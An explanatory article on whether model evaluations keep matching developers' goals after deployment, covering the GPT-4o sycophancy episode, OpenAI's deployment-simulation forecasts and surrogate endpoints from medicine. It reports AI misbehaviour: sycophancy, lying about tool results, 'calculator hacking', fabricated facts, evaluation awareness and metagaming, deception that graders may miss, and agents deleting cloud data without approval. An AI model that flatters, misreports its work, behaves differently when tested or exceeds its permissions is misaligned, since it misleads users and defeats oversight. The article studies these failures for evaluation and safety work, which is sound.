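# Checking after deployment whether a model's evaluation still measures what was wanted

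## What it means for an evaluation to match a specification

Developers train and judge machine-learning models by scores, such as test results, reviewers' ratings and benchmark rankings. These scores usually stand in for something slower or harder to measure, such as whether a customer's problem stays solved. An evaluation matches what people want from a system when a better score means that the system serves them better. A match that held during testing can fail once the model is in use, and developers may not notice because they are watching the score.

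### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had such a failure with an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

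OpenAI thought the sycophancy came from training. Its models first learn from good example answers, then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

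Before launch, offline evaluations, which run on prepared prompts without live users, generally looked good. In the A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users while the others kept the old version, the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results, launched the update, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

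OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's tests did not cover it. An expanded version of the spec had asked for a "firm sounding board" instead of a source of praise, as The Decoder reported before the update. The user trial was also a poor independent check. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to collect approval would tend to do well in the trial. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

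### Score, true value and the claim that connects them

The *specification* is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, whether or not they have written it down. OpenAI wrote much of its own in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down, which for the April update was the weighted mix of reward signals. The *evaluation objective* is the score developers use to judge the model, here the offline results and user trial metrics. The two objectives may be the same or different, and for this update they overlapped.

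Other writers use the word specification more broadly. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define it as the task of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers would like it to do. They distinguish the *ideal* specification, which is what the designers want, from the *design* specification, the simplified proxy they build in, and the *revealed* specification, the behaviour people then observe. In their example, a robot should ideally move a mug in good time without breaking anything, but its designers may program a reward for keeping some distance from other objects, with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. An evaluation has to match the ideal specification, which a robot can fail while doing very well on the programmed version.

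A score also applies to a particular *model instance*, meaning one set of weights together with its instructions, tools, filters, settings and serving software. When OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, it created a new instance without retraining. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the label GPT-4o stayed the same throughout the episode.

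Let M be the score and V the true value, meaning how well the system meets the specification. M is a *surrogate*, which developers measure in place of the *true outcome* (the result in the world) because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. Whether M matches V depends on the model instance, the *environments* (the inputs, users, tools and surroundings in which the model runs) and the *optimizer*. The optimizer is whatever selects a model or its outputs for a high score, such as a training algorithm, a search over many sampled answers, or a team choosing between two versions. M matches V if, across the choices that matter, the option with the higher average M in those environments also has the higher average V. The options are any two that the optimizer could choose between, such as an assistant before and after an edit to its instructions.

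Under this definition, an evaluation can match its specification even if the score M differs from the true value V. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that if M = aV + b, with a > 0 and the same a and b for every option, M and V rank all options identically. A correlation between M and V is too weak, because the two may rise and fall together in past cases while the option with the highest M still has a poor V. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want developers to validate a proxy under the selection that it will guide. Their own standard is looser than a full match in one respect: every option that reaches the top score must be acceptable. That standard is probably enough for many safety decisions.

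### A worse model and a broken match

Suppose a support assistant has no information about a new product, gives bad answers about it, and loses points on the team's test. V has fallen, and M has fallen with it. The model is worse, but the score still works, so the team can see the problem, try a repair, and use the score to check whether the repair helped.

The match is broken when V falls while M holds steady or rises, as with the GPT-4o update. It is also broken when V improves but M drops, and a team discards a good change as a result. In both cases the score needs attention before the model does, because a team that judges repairs by a broken score may choose the most harmful one. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite the Epic Sepsis model, which missed 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly raised an alert for 18% of patients. It had done well in internal validation,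 so a hospital that relied on those results had no sign of the problem.

The specification can change too. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier, and that it would now treat this use with great care. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec "a living document that evolves". When people revise what they want, V becomes a different quantity, and a score that fitted the old V may not fit the new one even though the model and its users have not changed. The related term *drift* means a change over time in the inputs, in the model instance, or in the relation between score and true outcome.

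### A worked example

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers support tickets. A second language model serves as the *grader*, the person or program that scores outputs. It reads each reply and marks the ticket as resolved or unresolved. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), whose running example is also a support agent, gives a definition the company can use for the true outcome. The problem must be solved, with no hand-off to a human and no repeat contact within seven days.

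In this invented example, the grader's mark agrees with the true outcome on 95% of simple tickets and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of tickets are simple, overall agreement is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Then the company publishes a good help page, fewer customers write in with easy questions, and the share of simple tickets falls to 40%. Agreement is now 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, even though neither the assistant nor the grader has changed.

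Agreement alone is not enough to tell whether the grader's errors favour the assistant or count against it. Suppose they all favour the assistant, and it actually resolves 90% of simple tickets and 50% of hard ones. The grader then marks 95% of the simple tickets and 90% of the hard ones as resolved.

| Simple tickets | Agreement | Marked as resolved (M) | Truly resolved (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 94% | 82% |
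| 40% | 74% | 92% | 66% |

True resolution drops by 16 points, but the score drops by only 2. With a perfect grader, the score would also have dropped by 16, and this would simply have been a case of worse performance.

A comparison with a rival assistant shows how the match can break. The rival resolves 70% of tickets of either kind and writes plain replies that the grader happens to judge correctly. With the old mix of tickets, the current assistant scores higher (94% to 70%) and also resolves more tickets (82% to 70%), so the company picks the better assistant if it goes by the score. With the new mix, the current assistant still scores higher (92% to 70%) but resolves fewer tickets (66% to 70%), so the company would pick the worse one.

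Replacing the model could lower agreement even if the tickets stay the same, because a grader that scores one model's replies accurately may misjudge another's. Selecting for high scores could also lower agreement, because the grader has overrated a growing share of the top-scoring replies. If this continues until V stops improving or gets worse, the result is *overoptimization*.

The 88% average also hid the 60% on hard tickets from the start, a pattern Mondal and Bhardwaj call distributional concealment. They reviewed 28 documented deployments in fields such as education, healthcare and software engineering, and found two other patterns, in which teams treat a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex or mistake short-term performance for lasting benefit. The thumbs-up clicks of April 2025 would fit either one. The cases show that the gap between scores and usefulness occurs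 in very different fields, but not how common it is, since Mondal and Bhardwaj report a gap throughout the set.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so a personality test needs an argument that its score reflects the trait. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of this requirement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks and defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. One of its examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence of how well someone would solve problems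 with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

Graders need the same scrutiny. *A Judge Should Know What Changed (2026)* argues that a valid grader's verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the property being judged, and must change when a small edit does. Seven language-model judges did far better on the first condition (0.945) than on the second (0.319), so a consistent grader may still be a poor one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure (2026)* compared 56 benchmarks and found that a shared reliance on language-model judges predicted similar scores more strongly than a shared concept did, so such benchmarks apparently measure the judge in part. Construct validity can also differ from model to model. *Position (2025)*, which argues against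 giving AI systems human tests, uses the example of a model with extra training on legal questions. The model's average on MMLU, a benchmark that spans many subjects, may rise while its chemistry gets worse, and it would be odd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

Matching a specification requires more than construct validity. A test can measure legal knowledge well and still be useless to a company that wants its support tickets resolved.

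### Three views on the evidence

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what would show that an evaluation matches its specification in use. Some rely mainly on representative tests before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, object that ordinary safety tests cover too little, use atypical prompts, and are often recognizable as tests. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently. Williams and colleagues instead take real conversations from an earlier deployment, have the new model write the next reply, and use the results to forecast how often it will misbehave.

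A second view is that only outcomes measured in use can confirm a match. Schultzberg argues that agreement between a grader and human reviewers does not tell a team which changes are safe to ship, and that the team needs a record of past changes for which it measured both the score and the effect on users. The third view holds that scores of any kind leave out two essential facts, how developers trained the model and what it learned to pursue. Two models can score the same on every test and still act differently in a situation the tests did not cover. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that training a system with a reward does not establish that the system maximizes that reward in use.

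In practice, each view draws on both kinds of evidence. Williams and colleagues check their forecasts against real traffic after release, and Schultzberg's method still relies on offline scores. They disagree about how much each kind of evidence can show, which depends on several narrower questions. The first is whether results carry over from tests to real use, including for failures so rare that a test may never produce one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of tests and judged them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The other questions are whether users reach the same instance that developers tested, whether the evaluation still matches the specification after further optimization of the score, whether anyone can observe the true outcome once the model is in use, and who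 should repeat the check and when.

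## The view that representative tests before release can predict behaviour in use

If the inputs in a test before release are a fair sample of what users will send, and the model answers them as it would in use, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use. Most safety tests don't provide this estimate because their prompts are deliberately difficult. A model that fails on 5% of those prompts might fail its users once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

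Deployment simulation, the OpenAI method that Williams and colleagues tested on several versions of GPT-5, is probably the most serious attempt so far at a representative test. It also provides the best argument for this view, because it turns a test result into a forecast that can be proved wrong.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how its successor, GPT-5.4, will behave. The method has five steps:

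1. The team draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and drops the rest. What remains is the *prefix*.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
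4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader prompt for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same frozen graders label GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the team compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r_c(X) for the rate when X is in use. Here the forecast is r_c(5.4 → 5.2), and the fifth step compares it with r_c(5.4). The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

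The fifth step compares the forecast with the rate in use. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25 hateful replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 39. The comparison also shows whether the list of misbehaviours was complete and whether each rate moved in the expected direction. An ordinary safety score can't be checked this way, because if a model passes 98% of a set of hard prompts, no rate measured in use has to equal 98%.

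However, the same graders score replies both in the simulation and in use. A grader that misses half of all deceptive replies will miss them in both settings, and the forecast could still look excellent. The fifth step tests whether the score M before release predicts M in use, but whether M matches the true value V depends on how accurate the graders are.

Replaying ordinary conversations with the GPT-4o update before launch would probably have produced flattering replies in the kind of context where users later saw them. Someone would still have had to recognise the flattery as a problem, so the outcome would have depended on the audit in the third step.

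### The design of the study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team used the GPT-5 conversations to make the first forecast, which left three forecasts to score. The results do not cover business customers, software that calls the models directly, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, or users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

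For each release, the team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate or encouraging delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team compared the simulation with two other ways of predicting rates. The first assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The second used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, which covers nine of the content categories. To predict rates from these prompts, the team fitted a line for each category between the logarithm of the test score and the logarithm of the real rate, using data from only three earlier models. The prompts were also not designed to estimate real rates. In its system card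 for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the April forecasts, which supply the main results, were blind to them. But the more realistic simulation did not exist when OpenAI decided to launch.

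### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). When they included the categories that the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

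The study covers only 13 cases, most of them retrospective. In a forum post about it, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to GPT-5.4, but the paper pools three releases, and only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* attributes the 54% to "standard tests", but that figure comes from one set of hard prompts. Three of that set's six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the set predicted no change. Without those three cases, the 92% becomes 9 of 10 and the 54% becomes 7 of 10.

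A bigger problem with using the 92% is that nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the hard prompts 16 times (59%). Those figures are closer to what a release team could expect. In its one miss among the large changes, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third, but the real rate rose by about two thirds.

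### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of category and release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others in every release, so a forecast that repeated the old rates would also correlate well with the new ones.

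That is why the assumption of unchanged rates is the harder rival. To compare the two for GPT-5.4, the team used a standard measure of how badly a forecast fits the observed counts. If a method forecasts rate p, and K of N sampled replies turn out to show the misbehaviour, its loss is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower loss is better, and the formula heavily penalises a near-zero forecast if the misbehaviour then appears often. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test found no evidence that it predicted better (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

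| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. But it also wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would halve, which raised its loss about as much as the accurate forecast for tools had lowered it. Common misbehaviours dominate this loss, so a couple of categories determine the average. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation the better method on average, while excluding lying about tools would have more than doubled its deficit. The result therefore leaves open which method is better on average.

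Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This defence is reasonable, because a forecast of no change can never give warning of a problem. However, a change the simulation predicts may be an error, and before release it looks the same as a real one.

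The simulation's rates were better than those from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team corrected a mistake in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones available before the launch, did better in 7 of 9 categories, but the difference was less statistically certain (p = 0.13).

The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate. Calculator hacking is also the method's one success at finding a new misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases. A retrospective audit of simulated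 GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before launch. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The statistical guarantee behind that finding assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only evidence for this assumption.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can miss because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation imitates the live product badly. Williams and colleagues separated the two once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own:

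- They compared r(5.4 → 5.4) with r(5.4). The model and the conversations are the same on both sides, so any gap comes from the simulated surroundings.
- They compared r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4). Both rates come from the simulation, so any gap comes from the change in conversations.

The simulated surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect surroundings, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since dealt with this.

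When old conversations were replayed to test a new model, the poor imitation of ChatGPT was a bigger problem than the change in conversations that a new model brings. This is a little surprising, and it supports the view, because engineers can improve the imitation but can't obtain next month's conversations in advance. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products only a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are weak evidence about a model with new abilities or tools. Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week under a single model, often by more than they did from one release to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of a long stretch of them.

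### Simulating tools for coding agents

The environment matters even more for a coding agent, which may call hundreds of tools to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Testers often cannot exactly reconstruct everything those tools touched, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate tool responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model was then shown one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none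 of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

Simulated continuations can look real and still contain the wrong amount of misbehaviour, so comparing rates is more relevant. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, the simulated rates agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars". In later system cards, a newer model acting as the judge mistook simulated continuations for real ones about 42% of the time, so it could tell them apart slightly more often than chance.

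### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A representative test should also be harder to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how it is graded or overseen.

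| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Traditional tests seem to be recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations that the detector misclassified mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulation produced even less awareness than real use on the two chain-of-thought measures. A commenter on the forum post suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt such awareness.

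These figures come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. A candidate model usually continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, which might reveal that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results for simulated Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the gap may reflect a greater tendency in Astra to infer that it is being tested as much as a less convincing simulation. These rates also don't measure whether awareness changes what a model does. OpenAI regards the rate at which simulated runs passed as real, 42.6%, as the better indicator, and it reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in simulation and in use. Even so, it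 no longer seems safe to assume that newer models acting as agents will show the near-perfect agreement found with GPT-5.2.

### The same test with public conversations

Outsiders can't run this test as described because only OpenAI has its users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

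The errors are concentrated where chat has changed most. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Two thirds of their WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. But the old chats did bring out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although nobody had seen that behaviour when users wrote those chats.

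Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that appear in both rankings, the order agreed almost perfectly with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. They are unsure why. Ordinary chats may carry a signal about serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common, minor failures. Outsiders still cannot carry out the fifth step, because the real rates needed to check a public forecast are private.

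### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and no outside group appears to have published a replication. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content, but warned that both the traffic and its own processing drift over time. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. Because a forecast that cannot be checked is no better than an ordinary test result, the fifth step requires a developer to preserve the old procedure while improving the new one. OpenAI said it would make this a priority for later system cards.

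The same document describes two improvements. OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models on the same conversations, so that errors common to both largely cancel. Before the new release, it also replays the old model's own traffic to measure how good the simulated surroundings are. For GPT-5.5, imperfections in those surroundings still caused a median error of a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI checked one forecast about agents against actual use. Simulated Codex tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation suggested a decrease, with 34 such actions flagged in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a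 signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

### Limits that the authors accept

Williams and colleagues name the graders as one weak point. A grader often needs to read the model's chain of thought to catch deception, and future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. This may already be starting, since OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less revealing than that of earlier models. A fall in the simulated rate of deception could then mean that the model deceives less or that the grader detects less of it. The check after release uses the same grader, so it would not distinguish between these explanations.

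A forecast also holds only for the mix of conversations in the sample, and a new tool, a product change or a world event can alter the mix in use. In the earlier example of the support assistant, replaying last month's tickets could not have accounted for the help page that later removed most of the easy ones. The sample will also contain few rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate these experiments can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it still relies on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke them.

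Some people at OpenAI doubt that any test before release can be enough. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably come to light only when people use a model in the full range of real situations, and proposes looking for them in how users respond.

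## The view that only outcomes measured in use can confirm the match

Like model developers now, doctors in the 1980s had to choose between a quick measurement and a slow outcome. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed those beats, and a heart recording could show this effect long before anyone could count deaths. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for severe cases, and that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take them before any follow-up trial had checked whether they saved lives.

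People who want outcomes measured in use put little trust in a language model's test score. They think someone could perfectly predict how often a grader will flag a model's replies and still not know whether the model serves its users better.

### The CAST trial and Prentice's criterion

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally compared the drugs with a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the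 trial.

The drugs had already produced the desired result on the surrogate measure in every patient who entered the comparison, so a better recorder or a more careful count of heartbeats would not have revealed the problem.

In the same year Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. He turned this into two main conditions:

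- The surrogate must carry information about the true outcome.
- Once we know a patient's surrogate history, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the true outcome. If λ is the death rate at time t, S the surrogate's history up to then and x the treatment, then λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S).

If both conditions had held in CAST, fewer extra beats would have meant a lower risk of death. The patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats, but more of them died. So at least one condition was false, probably the second, since the link between extra beats and death was well documented.

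Under this definition, whether something is a surrogate depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often anything would qualify. Later statisticians found his conditions hard to check, and Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the conditions are equivalent to his definition only for outcomes with two possible values.

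### Why a good predictor can mislead about a treatment

Fleming and DeMets write that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Patients with more extra heartbeats die more often, but this correlation doesn't show how a drug that reduces the extra beats will affect deaths, which is what a doctor choosing a drug needs to know.

They give several reasons why a drug's effect on a surrogate can fail to match its effect on survival. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing death. The disease may also kill by several routes, and the drug may affect only the one the surrogate tracks, or only those it misses. The most important reason, they think, is that the drug may have other effects that nobody intended or thought to measure. They admit that their explanations for particular failures are speculative, because even in hindsight nobody fully understood the diseases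 or the drugs.

Treatments that lower cholesterol have differed in their effect on mortality, so someone who knew only that a treatment lowered cholesterol could not have predicted whether it would reduce deaths. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which diets and drugs lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

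The same thing can happen with a support assistant. Suppose replies that get high grades usually also solve the customer's problem, because easy problems lead to both. An edit that makes every reply sound more confident could raise the grades without helping to solve any problem. The grade would still predict quite well which tickets get resolved.

Medical statisticians responded by looking at many trials together. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more, the surrogate's result in a new trial helps predict the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this *trial-level surrogacy* and stresses that only a set of randomized trials can establish it. Because it concerns prediction, it can hold even if the surrogate plays no part in causing the outcome. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies the thresholds of a German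 health-care institute, which regards a correlation between treatment effects as weak up to 0.7 and as strong from 0.85. For familiar surrogates, the correlation is often not strong. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that a cancer treatment's effect on the time before the disease progresses is usually only weakly or moderately associated with its effect on survival.

### Four kinds of validity

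Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, carries this idea over to products that use language models. Each release takes the place of a clinical trial. A release can be any change that a team might ship, such as a new prompt, a different way of retrieving documents or a new model. He distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid:

| Level | What the evidence compares | Question about a support assistant |
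|---|---|---|
| Output | Grader's and people's verdicts on single replies | Does the grader recognise a good reply? |
| Cross-system | Rankings of different models | Do people prefer the model with the higher score? |
| Unit | Score and outcome for the same user | Does a release affect users only through what the score measures? |
| Trial | Changes in score and outcome across past releases | Do releases that raise the score also resolve more tickets? |

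Developers usually collect evidence for the first two rows, but the decision to ship depends on the last row. The unit level is Prentice's condition. A team can rarely check it for an offline test, because the test scores replies to stored tasks with no user attached.

Schultzberg proves that the unit and trial levels are independent. In one construction, every release raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and within each release the outcome depends on the release only through the score. But a coin toss decides whether the total effect on the outcome is +1 or −1. Prentice's condition holds in every release, yet a team learns nothing from a new score gain about whether users will benefit. In the reverse construction, each release changes the score and the outcome by the same amount, so the change in score perfectly predicts the change in outcome, but Prentice's condition fails because each user's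 score is a noisy measurement.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Let ΔM be a release's true effect on the score and ΔV its true effect on the outcome. A team can't observe either directly, so it estimates ΔM from a finite set of test tasks and ΔV from a finite A/B test.

Schultzberg gives the example of a support assistant whose team has a log of 200 past releases. The releases' true effects on the score have a variance of 4, so a typical effect differs from the average by 2 percentage points. Their true effects on ticket resolution have a variance of only 0.09, so a typical effect differs from the average by 0.3 points. The squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, so the correlation is about 0.77, which makes the score a moderate surrogate by the German thresholds.

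The test measures ΔM with a standard error of 1 point, and the A/B tests measure ΔV with a standard error of 0.3 points. Noise adds to the variance of each estimate, so the share of the variance that is real is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the score, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the outcome.

If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they increase the variances without changing the covariance. The squared correlation in the team's log therefore tends towards 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that treated 0.24 as the true value might discard a useful test.

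Teams normally report a standard error with each result, so they can correct for noise by subtracting its average variance from the variance in the log. In Schultzberg's simulations this removes most of the bias, but the corrected figure is still typically off by about 0.17 with 200 releases, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as signal on both sides.

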